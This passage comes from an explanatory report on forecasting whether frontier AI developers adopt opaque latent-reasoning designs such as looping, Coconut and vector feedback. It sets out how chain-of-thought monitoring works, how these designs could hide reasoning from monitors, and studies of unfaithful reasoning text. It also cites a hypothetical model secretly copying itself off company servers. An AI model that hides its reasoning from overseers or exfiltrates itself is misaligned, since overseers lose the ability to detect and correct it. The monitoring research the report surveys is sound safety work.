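# Forecasting the Adoption and Tractability of Opaque and Interpretable AI Architectures

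## What makes an AI architecture opaque or interpretable, and what can be forecast about it?

An AI system's architecture determines which operations the system carries out, in what order, and what information passes between them. An architecture is interpretable to the extent that people can follow how the system gets from a question to an answer, and opaque to the extent that they cannot. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are partly interpretable. They do some of their reasoning in ordinary text, which developers read to catch mistakes and misbehaviour, and the rest in long lists of numbers that nobody can yet read well. A new design could move more of the reasoning into the numbers. Forecasters try to estimate whether and when the developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) will adopt such a design, and how readable further research could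 keep the resulting systems.

### One pass through a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model converts each input token into a string of numbers called an embedding, then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which feeds its results into the next (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In a transformer, the design that underlies nearly all frontier models, each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then works on each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next and draws one token from that distribution (*Reflections on Neuralese*).

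These steps make up one forward pass, which produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again on eleven tokens, then on twelve, and so on until the answer is complete.

Many of those tokens may not be part of the answer. Developers train current models to write a chain of thought first, which is text a model produces for its own use in working towards an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm. Later passes take that 13 as input, like any other text in the context, and add 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm.

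### Why long reasoning passes through text

Within a pass, information moves up from one layer to the next and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it out as a token and the next pass takes that token as input. A longer question adds parallel computation but hardly any depth, because the extra tokens go through the same layers side by side.

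Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a safety argument on this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, probably require planning and extended reasoning. Extended reasoning requires working memory to hold intermediate results, and for a long enough chain of steps, a transformer's only such memory is its chain of thought. Some of the reasoning behind a severe harm should therefore appear in text, where a monitor has a chance of catching it. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, contains the same premise that standard architectures cannot reason at length without a chain of thought.

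A model's serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, limits how long a computation it can do before writing a token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94 layers and 235 billion parameters. Only 22 billion of those are active for any one token, because each layer sends the token to only 8 of its 128 "experts". The experts work in parallel and add no depth. A footnote in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives five serial operations per layer, three in the attention block and two in the MLP block, which makes 94 × 5 = 470 steps per pass. A problem that needs 3,000 consecutive steps therefore takes at least seven passes, with at least six written tokens between them. In practice it would take many more, since a single token carries very little information.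 If the model writes 10,000 tokens, it can chain together 4.7 million steps.

Counting five steps per layer is one convention among several. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that "layer" has no settled definition, and uses circuit depth instead. Circuit depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, most of them on two numbers at a time, when everything that can run in parallel does. Adding up 1,024 numbers then takes ten steps, because 512 pairs are added at once, then 256, and so on. On this measure Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, has a depth of at most 4,490. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) allows each step to do somewhat more and arrives at 1,954 for the same model. The cruder count of five per layer gives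 130. Each figure is correct under its own definition, but a forecast that mixes them would be wrong.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues approximate the depth as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model, S the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the text adds one step per layer. Doubling the layers doubles everything. On this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

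### What the text does not guarantee

The argument from depth shows that some of the information a model relies on is in the text, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use tokens with meanings that nobody can decode. They think this is unlikely for current models, because developers first train them to predict human writing and words tend to keep their usual meanings afterwards. They also warn that much heavier training that rewards only correct answers might weaken this tendency. Harmless-looking text may also accompany other reasoning that stayed in the model's activations, and some dangerous actions may take so little reasoning that one pass through the model is enough.

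A separate worry is whether a model's explanations are faithful. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies everything that was causally important to the answer and correctly describes how those things fit together. One common test plants an answer in the prompt and, when the model goes along with it, checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. In the results they review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are from early 2025. Researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described only carrying digits, as taught in school.

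This damages the argument from depth less than it first appears to. A model that finds the answer in the prompt, or has to add two small numbers, does not need the text at all, and Korbak and colleagues object that such tests do not separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

On harder problems, a chain of thought can be legible and necessary to the answer without showing which sentences mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a model's reasoning off after each step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. On a competition geometry problem, two steps looked almost identical because both suggested there might be an error. One had no effect, while the other, which uncovered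 a sign error in the position of a single point, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models asked to identify the steps that mattered beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of it.

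### Three things to read, and a scale

To learn how a system reached its answer, someone can examine the model's internal numbers, its reasoning text (the chain of thought), or the ordinary code around the model. White-box methods examine the numbers, and some researchers try to build models that are interpretable by design, so that people can understand the internal parts from the start. The Frontier Model Forum judged in January 2026 that such methods did not yet give as much insight as the chain of thought. The surrounding code, which sends prompts to the model, gives it tools and stores its notes, is the easiest of the three to inspect. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, people can read and audit this code in full, while the calls to the model remain black boxes.

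Systems are often readable in some senses and opaque in others. A company can publish all of an agent's code and all the internal numbers of the model inside it, and outsiders will know exactly which calls happened in which order but very little about why the model answered as it did. If the model also writes a clear chain of thought, outsiders can follow both the sequence of calls and the written reasoning, but the model's internal computation is still opaque.

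It therefore helps to treat opaque and interpretable as two ends of a scale. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose opaque serial depth, the number of serial steps a model can take before its reasoning must pass through readable text. The table places four designs on this scale, assuming 470 steps per pass for each.

| Design | What carries the reasoning onward | Steps before readable text |
|---|---|---|
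| Ordinary transformer with a chain of thought | Written tokens | 470 |
| Looped transformer that runs its whole stack four times per token | Internal numbers within the pass, then a written token | 1,880 |
| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps long | Internal numbers, which go straight back in as input | 470,000 |
| Opaque long-term memory | Stored internal numbers, which later runs read and rewrite | No fixed limit |

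Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, also called recurrent depth. Knowing that a model is looped is not enough to tell how opaque it is. Sheffield and colleagues note that a stack of 60 layers run twice is about as deep as an ordinary stack of 120.

A design's place on the scale also depends on what counts as readable, which experts disagree about. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated steps, passing some internal numbers along with the draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* compares it with its closest ordinary counterpart, Gemma 4 26B A4B. DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep (608,016 against 21,235) if what passes between the steps counts as unreadable, but 1.1 times as deep if it counts as readable. Google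 DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what the extra numbers encode. Sheffield and colleagues still class the design as deep, and expect such decoding to work less well as models grow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest settling such cases by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate step alone, or by checking whether training shaped that step to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues chose a version of the second test because it gives an answer before anyone has trained the model. Under their version, a model keeps its low score even if its chain of thought degenerates into gibberish during ordinary training. A forecast about architecture is therefore not quite the same as a forecast about monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's relevant behaviour and intentions from its text and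 actions.

### What forecasters estimate

Forecasts in this area concern three quantities. One is prevalence, the share of AI systems that use a given technique. If one model in ten uses looping and that model serves 90% of all users, the prevalence of looping is 10% counted by models and 90% counted by users. The Longterm Wiki gives agents built from models and surrounding code a 25–40% chance of being the dominant paradigm when transformative AI arrives, but the meaning of that estimate depends on whether "dominant" refers to the number of systems or the number of users.

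An adoption date is the date when a specified kind of system first uses a technique to a specified degree. A small experimental model in a lab may have used the technique years earlier.

Tractability is how much progress on a problem we can expect from a given amount of further effort. For example, finding a model's hidden goals is tractable if twice as many researchers would find twice as many of them. Even an important problem is intractable if more researchers would make hardly any more progress. Estimates of tractability are mostly ratings, since there is seldom a single event to bet on.

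A forecast of an adoption date can be settled by an event, such as a frontier developer releasing a model able to run more than 10,000 serial steps without readable text. A forecaster might give this a 10% probability by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2040. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about half of the many claims they give a 50% probability will come true by their deadlines. The forecast also implies an 80% probability that the release happens between the end of 2027 and the end of 2040. The last 10% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens.

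Scoring this forecast requires resolution criteria that define which companies are frontier developers, whether a model used only inside a company counts, what a step is and what readable means. Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* sets out criteria for a prediction market. To count as primarily using text, an AI must have no path of more than 100,000 heavy operations (such as matrix multiplications) that bypasses words some people can understand, and must use at least a million serial operations per answer. The words need not faithfully reflect the AI's reasoning. Roger estimated that a pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, takes about 400 operations. At a millisecond each, roughly the pace of a neuron, 100,000 steps equal 1 minute 40 seconds of human thought.

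*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts this definition but lowers the limit to 10,000, on the grounds that 100,000 unreadable steps would already be a large departure from models that manage about 500. If each pass takes 470 steps, a latent chain of thought crosses the lower limit on its 22nd pass and the higher one on its 213th. A model that uses 50 passes would therefore count as a break with text-based reasoning only under the lower limit, and forecasters who agree on the engineering could publish very different probabilities if they use different limits. Roger also planned to resolve the question himself, relying on speculation about the architecture. A judge may have little else to go on, since developers rarely publish the designs of their best models, but this means traders are betting partly on how one person will interpret rumours.

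## How common is each kind of architecture today, and how is that counted?

Nobody has to rely on rumours about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download the files and see how many layers there are and how they connect. By late November 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue by a machine-learning researcher, had fact sheets for 93 models released that year, most of them open. This is how they divide:

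| Family | Examples | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | Gemma 4 31B, Granite 4.1 30B | 14 (15%) |
| Mixture-of-experts transformer | DeepSeek V4-Pro, Mistral Large 4 | 51 (55%) |
| Hybrid, with state-space or similar layers | Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 28 (30%) |
| Text diffusion | None in the gallery | 0 |
| Interpretable by design | None in the gallery | 0 |

Four of the models in the first two rows are also looped. Of the 28 hybrids, 20 use mixture-of-experts layers and 8 are dense, which brings the totals to 71 mixture-of-experts models and 22 dense ones.

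### How the families differ

A dense transformer uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model, such as Qwen3-235B, uses only a few of its experts. Using experts adds no depth, so the two designs rank the same on the scale of readability if they have the same number of layers, but they differ in how much compute they use. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, about 3%. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 94 mixture-of-experts models, which use a median of 5.5%.

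Dense models are now mostly small. The largest dense model among the gallery's 93 has 33 billion parameters, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have 2.8 trillion. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a family that contains both kinds, with sizes from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters.

Hybrids replace many of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. Most use state-space layers such as Mamba, or a close relative called linear attention, which compress the earlier text into a running memory of fixed size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 layers of this kind and 24 with ordinary attention. People can read neither the running memory nor the numbers that ordinary attention stores. The updates to the memory are linear, so a computer can combine many of them in parallel. For both reasons, hybrids sit close to ordinary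 transformers on the scale. Models with no attention are very rare. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists one, xLSTM 7B, among 138 models from all years.

The four looped models in the gallery, which run some of their layers more than once per token, are GLM-5.4, Inkling 2 Mini, Nanbeige 4.2 and a 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through the equivalent of 106 layers. At five steps per layer, that is 530 steps, compared with 470 for Qwen3-235B, which does not loop. Inkling 2 Mini runs half of its 24 layers three times but reaches only 240 steps. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, a looped model about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-235B, reaches 960 steps by running 48 layers four times.

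The main open text-diffusion model is DiffusionGemma, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) introduced as experimental in *DiffusionGemma*. It drafts text in blocks of 256 tokens, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026). It is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a survey could put it in either family. Its place on the scale depends on whether its intermediate steps count as readable, as explained above. The gallery is a curated selection that omits DiffusionGemma, so a zero in the table does not mean that no such model exists.

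None of the 93 fact sheets describes a model that is interpretable by design. Such a model would rank at the readable end of the scale even if it were deep.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

The most capable models are mostly closed, and outsiders have to piece together their designs from four kinds of evidence.

Developers' published reports are the most reliable evidence of a model's architecture, because a company has little to gain from misstating it in an official document. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a design that lets a model grow without a matching rise in the computation per token. The description omits how many layers the model has and whether any of them loop. It also applies to only one model, and a developer can change the design from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's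 *Model cards*, an index of these documents, had 28 entries under Gemini in November 2026, up to Gemini 4 Argon.

Speed and price give a rough idea of how much computation a model uses per token. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, so judging by speed alone, it could be mistaken for a far smaller dense model. Better chips, discounts and add-on modules that guess several tokens ahead make these estimates less reliable. Looping is even harder to detect from speed and price. As Raschka explains, running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and just as much memory for the earlier text. Looping does save memory for the weights, but customers never see how much memory the weights use.

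Text diffusion is easier to spot because it is so fast. In *DiffusionGemma*, Willison (2026) recorded 857 tokens a second from Gemini Diffusion, an earlier Google experiment, and about 550 a second from DiffusionGemma (2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds). Willison already knew what both models were, but speed alone would not have proved that they used diffusion, because specialised chips can run ordinary transformers at similar speeds.

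Statements by staff come from a named person, but the speaker chooses what to leave vague. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in GPT-6 Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This helps in estimating opacity because it rules out a huge increase in depth per pass, but it does not show whether Astra loops. Raschka notes that OpenAI could have doubled the number of ordinary layers instead of looping.

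Leaks are often more specific and harder to check. Anonymous sources report that Astra loops, and Raschka considers the reports very likely to be right, partly because looping has done well in published experiments. Such a claim deserves more confidence when a second person with separate access confirms it, but not when other websites repeat it. sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on software systems, describes Claude as dense, unlike its leading competitors. That claim rests on a single post from January 2026, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

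### One list, three shares

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how common looping is and starts with five models: Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Mistral Large 4, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-6 Astra. The first four have open weights and do not loop. Astra is closed, but if the forecaster accepts the leak that it loops, 20% of the models are looped.

Weighting the models by use requires traffic data. One source is OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Tunguz, an investor, reports that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens there and closed models 30.9%, excluding models that the data did not identify. If the four open models on the list represent all open models, and Astra represents all closed ones, looping has a share of about 31%. If the forecaster counts only Astra, the most capable model on the list, the share is 100%.

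| What the forecaster counts | Looping's share if the leak is right | If the leak is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the list | 20% | 0% |
| Tokens, with OpenRouter's split | 31% | 0% |
| The most capable model only | 100% | 0% |

The choice of denominator moves the answer from 20% to 100%, and a single unconfirmed report decides whether it is above zero at all.

Counting models gives a little-used model the same weight as a very popular one, and it counts close relatives separately. Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code share a text architecture but appear in the gallery as three models, and Ember-1 is a version of Kimi K3 that another company trained further. Traffic figures depend on whose traffic they cover. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model, and Tunguz acknowledges that the service is not the whole AI economy. People who use the ChatGPT or Gemini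 apps do not go through OpenRouter, so a count of users would give closed models much more weight.

Counting only frontier models is most relevant to many safety questions, but there are few of them and they change quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks which models set records on an index that combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 on 16 April. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3 is. If the frontier is defined as the current record holder, the share of mixture-of-experts models went from 100% to unknown on 16 April. A wider definition, such as the best model from each leading developer, avoids these jumps but includes more models with undisclosed designs. If the frontier consists of the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and only OpenAI's is reported to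 loop, the share of looping models could be anywhere from a third to 100%.

### Are 95% of frontier models dense?

The Longterm Wiki's claim that dense transformers make up over 95% of frontier models does not hold in late 2026. A single mixture-of-experts model on a list of twenty or fewer frontier models puts the dense share at 95% or lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, is one of the first five record holders on Epoch AI's list, which starts in September 2024, so at most 80% of those five were dense. The true share may be much lower, since the other four are OpenAI models with undisclosed designs.

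Open models are even further from the claim. Only 24% of the gallery's 2026 models are dense, or 15% without the hybrids, and the dense ones are the small ones. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major frontier open-weight model released in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts. The figure would still be wrong if models were weighted by use, because Gemini and all the large open models together would have to account for less than 5% of use. Even if Claude turns out to be dense, one developer's models would not be enough to offset all the others.

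The Longterm Wiki's figure could have been reasonable a few years earlier. Of the 94 sparse models Raschka lists, one is from 2024, 19 are from 2025 and 74 are from 2026. Part of this increase arises because Raschka's gallery dates from March 2026 and covers earlier years less fully. But some developers did switch to sparse models. Mistral Small was a dense model with 24 billion parameters until March 2026, when Mistral replaced it with a mixture of experts with 119 billion. Readers can't tell whether a percentage published without a date or a list of models was always wrong or is now out of date.

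This error matters less for a forecast about opacity than its size suggests. Switching from dense to mixture-of-experts layers does not by itself add serial steps before the next readable token, so the dense share could fall from 95% to 15% without models becoming any more opaque. The share of models that run each layer only once per token is more useful. In the gallery, that share is 89 of 93, or about 96%, so reading "95% dense" as "95% conventional" gives nearly the right number, though only by coincidence.

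The 96% may also fall soon. One of the gallery's 70 models from January to September 2026 is looped, compared with three of the 23 from October and November. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but if one had begun, an average over the whole year would hide it.

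## How does hidden reasoning work, and why would developers adopt or avoid it?

Looping is one of two basic ways to let a model reason further before it writes anything. The other is to feed the model's last internal vector back in as the next input, instead of a written token. In both, the model carries reasoning forward in its internal numbers without writing it out, which researchers call latent reasoning. The best-known experiments with both methods date from 2024 and 2025 and used small models. Larger tests, mostly of looping, followed in 2026.

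### Coconut: a vector in place of a word

An ordinary model turns the final vector of each pass into a token and starts the next pass from that token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, kept the vector and dropped the token. Their method, Coconut (short for "Chain of Continuous Thought"), has four steps:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that switches it into latent mode.
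2. It runs a pass and uses the final vector, unchanged, as the input at the next position.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times (six for maths problems).
4. A second marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

A model that has only received words as input cannot use such vectors, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. They started with maths problems that had fully written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with two vectors, the first two steps with four, and the first three with six, and finally deleted any text remaining before the answer. At each stage, they scored the model only on the text that was left. Training therefore optimised the vectors to help predict the text that followed, not to encode the deleted steps.

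The tests used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. GSM8k is a set of school maths problems. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues wrote, is a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through linked statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer with no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
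| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On maths, Coconut scored twice as high as a model that answered immediately, but written reasoning scored higher still. On ProsQA, Coconut appears to beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but most of that gain must have come from the training schedule. A control that used the same training stages with pause tokens, which carry no result from one pass to the next, came within half a point of Coconut.

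Hao and colleagues also found signs that one vector can hold several options at once. In one puzzle, the model's most likely next step after the first vector had a probability of only 0.33. After the second vector, the model gave 0.87 to a step that followed from a different option. A written step would have committed it to one path earlier. Holding several options may well help on harder problems, but the control shows that ProsQA does not require it.

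Researchers have not scaled Coconut up much since. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, about a sixtieth the size of Qwen3-235B.

### Recurrent depth: the same layers again

Suppose a model has four layers and runs the middle two three times. A token's numbers go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of eight steps. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses this example to show that such a model is as deep as an ordinary one with eight layers. It has only half as many weights for storing knowledge, though. It writes a token after the eighth step, as usual. A Coconut model with the same four layers and three latent vectors would make four passes, or 16 steps, before its first word. With ten vectors, it would take 44 steps.

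*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers process the text, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two closing layers produce the probabilities for the next token. With 32 repeats, the depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core starts from a random vector. On each repeat it receives its own previous output and the output of the opening layers, which helps keep the process stable. The number of repeats varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so that users could choose how much computation to use.

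After each prediction during training, the training program compares the result with the real next token and traces the error from the last layer back to the first, calculating how to adjust the weights along the way. This requires storing results from every repeat it traces through, which takes a great deal of memory when there are dozens of repeats. Geiping and colleagues therefore traced the error back through only the last 8 repeats, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation. In a run with 32 repeats, the adjustments still change all 32, because the repeats share the same weights, but they don't account for how the first 24 contributed to the error.

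Huginn's performance clearly depended on its loops. It scored 42% on GSM8k with 32 repeats and 0% with one. Earlier in training, after 180 billion tokens, it scored 10%, compared with 2% for a version trained without repeats. This second comparison overstates the benefit of looping, because the version without repeats ran 8 layers per token and Huginn ran about 132.

A fairer comparison is with OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model that scored 66%. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much compute per token as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training Huginn on 0.8 trillion tokens took about 32 × 0.8 = 26 units, and training OLMo on 4 trillion took 7 × 4 = 28. OLMo did much better with about the same compute. However, its developers also had better training data, and Geiping and colleagues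 had enough computing time for only one full run, so looping does not account for the whole gap.

Later work suggests that the shortcut in training was part of the problem. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, carried out nearly 600 training runs with models of up to 919 million parameters. They fitted a formula for how much a repeated block of layers is worth, relative to running the block once:

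g(T, B) = exp[1.112 × (1 − T^(−0.237) × B^(−1.022))]

T is the number of repeats, and B is the number that corrections pass back through. If g is 2, the block is equivalent to one twice its size. Going backwards through a repeat takes twice as much compute as going forwards, so four repeats with full corrections take 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 units. Eight repeats with corrections through the last two also take 12 (8 + 2 × 2). The formula gives 2.50 for the four repeats and 2.18 for the eight. It also never rises above 3.04, however many repeats a developer adds.

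### Looping on a fixed budget

Looping saves no computation, and for dense models, two different blocks still make a better model than one block run twice. Under the formula of Xiong and colleagues, a fully trained block run twice is equivalent to 1.91 different blocks, slightly less than the 2 that could be run with the same computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) estimates that a block run r times is equivalent to only r^0.46 blocks, or about 1.38 when it runs twice. Looping can still suit a developer who is short of memory. In one of Xiong's tests, a looped model with 344 million parameters slightly outperformed an ordinary one with 471 million, but used 8% more training compute.

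Looping gave better results in mixture-of-experts models, which now include nearly all the largest open models. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, compares looped and ordinary versions with almost the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier text. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, each 1,280 numbers wide with 192 experts. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 in all. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the layers to 1,056 numbers, then raised the number of experts to 288 to restore the lost parameters. Across models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reached the same quality with 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute.

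*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models at equal training time instead. Its 20-billion-parameter looped model, Loopie, overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model after about 600 billion tokens. Loopie does about 1.4 times as much computation per token, but because it stores fewer layers, the hardware had room for larger batches and ran more efficiently. At a smaller scale, *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) found that a looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests. The two took the same compute to train, but the looped model took more to run.

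Chen and colleagues suggest that experts help because a mixture-of-experts model can send a token to different experts on the second repeat, whereas a dense model uses exactly the same weights both times. This is probably not the whole explanation, since *SMELT* found that the model chooses largely the same experts in both repeats.

The 2026 studies agree more closely on how many repeats to use. *SMELT* chose two over three or four, and Gao and colleagues also chose two, as did the developers of Nanbeige 4.2, one of the looped models in the gallery. According to Raschka, the Nanbeige team found that more repeats added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Forecasters should therefore estimate the adoption of looping separately from the adoption of deep hidden reasoning. If Qwen3-235B ran its whole stack twice, it would take 940 steps per token, less than a tenth of the 10,000-step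 limit in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. The best number of repeats could still rise, because Chen and colleagues found that models with more experts continue to improve over more repeats.

### How much a written token leaves out

*13 Arguments*, which Arike compiled from conversations about whether developers will switch to hidden reasoning, lists six arguments for a transition and seven against. The first argument in favour is that converting reasoning to text loses information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. Each of Huginn's internal vectors contains 5,280 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it can hold 84,480 bits, roughly 5,000 times as much.

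That ratio greatly overstates what a model would gain by passing on the vector. Later passes can still read the numbers stored at earlier positions, so most of the information is not lost. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model lacks a route from a high layer back to a lower one. A model can also write more than one token, and a hundred tokens can carry up to 1,660 bits.

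Many of the bits in a vector also don't affect the output. Wang and colleagues reconstructed a model's stored numbers with an error of about 1%, and the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same at 99.88% of positions. The final vector also partly duplicates the token, since it is mainly used to predict that token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested feeding back vectors from different depths and got the best results from a layer somewhat below the top.

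Both teams built models that pass internal numbers along with each token, so their results directly measure how much the extra information helps. This channel has thousands of times the capacity of the token alone. Wang and colleagues combine the last vector with the new token's embedding to make the next input. Xiong's team lets every layer read the deeper layers' results from the previous position. Wang's 1-billion-parameter models match or come close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and Xiong's 1.6-billion-parameter model performs like an ordinary one trained on 1.38 times as much.

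The gains are real but uneven. Wang's model scored 71.8% on GSM8k after training on 400 billion tokens. An ordinary model scored 68.4% after the same amount of training, and another scored 70.1% after training on a trillion tokens. On a coding test, Wang's model beat the ordinary model trained on 400 billion tokens but lost to the one trained on a trillion.

This kind of feedback could hide far more reasoning than two loops could, even though the model still writes a token at every step. Wang and colleagues point out that feedback adds no total depth, since an ordinary model also chains its passes together through the text. But feedback lets the chain run through the vectors as well. A model with feedback could therefore pass the 10,000-step limit as quickly as one with a latent chain of thought, and anyone who counts only models that stop writing a chain of thought would miss it.

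### More reinforcement learning and more research

A second argument for adoption is that developers now do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. In pre-training, an ordinary transformer learns from every position in a text at once, and passing vectors from one position to the next interferes with this. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, so passing vectors between tokens adds little overhead. According to Arike, labs once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied that the company had used about the same amount for each.

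However, reinforcement learning often has a parallel step too. If a slightly older copy of the model wrote the attempts, the program has to calculate how likely the current copy would be to write them. An ordinary transformer does this for a whole attempt in one pass. A model with feedback would need the current copy's vectors, which it can get only by working through the attempt one token at a time, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes in a row. Wang and colleagues found that about three parallel passes give a good approximation, but they have not tried this in reinforcement learning. Looped models avoid the problem because they pass no vectors between tokens. Gao and colleagues trained one, Loopie, with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it still writes out its reasoning.

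The 2026 evidence strengthens the argument from active research more than any other argument in favour. When Arike compiled the list, the main examples were Coconut and Huginn, and Arike conceded that neither had impressive scores or had led to larger models. That objection no longer applies to looping, which researchers have tested on models with up to 54 billion parameters and Z.ai used in GLM-5.4. It still applies to Coconut, and partly to feedback alongside the text, which has had good results on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

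Arike's remaining arguments for hidden reasoning are harder to use to predict when developers will adopt it. One is that a model that can reason in vectors can also write text, so it can do everything an ordinary model can and more. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't establish whether the benefits will outweigh the drawbacks in 2027 or in 2047. Arike lists analogies with human thought both for and against hidden reasoning, since some people report thinking without words and others cannot help using them.

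### What holds developers back

The first obstacle is a lack of training data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, and a model that reasons in text can learn from it, but no similar collection of reasoning in vectors exists. For example, without written solutions to start from, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. Looped models and models with feedback avoid this problem by learning to predict ordinary text.

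Even so, training on written examples seems to make a model go back to written reasoning. At first, Wang's model often wrote out less reasoning than usual, as if it were doing some of it in its vectors. The effect faded with further training on worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the examples came from ordinary models, which have to write everything out. They suggest training the model on its own attempts instead, but have not tested this. For now, the evidence supports the view that human and machine text will delay any replacement of the chain of thought but will not delay looping.

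The loss of parallel training was probably the strongest technical objection when Arike wrote, and 2026 research has weakened it the most. To train on six latent vectors, Coconut needs seven passes in a row. Wang and colleagues found a cheaper way:

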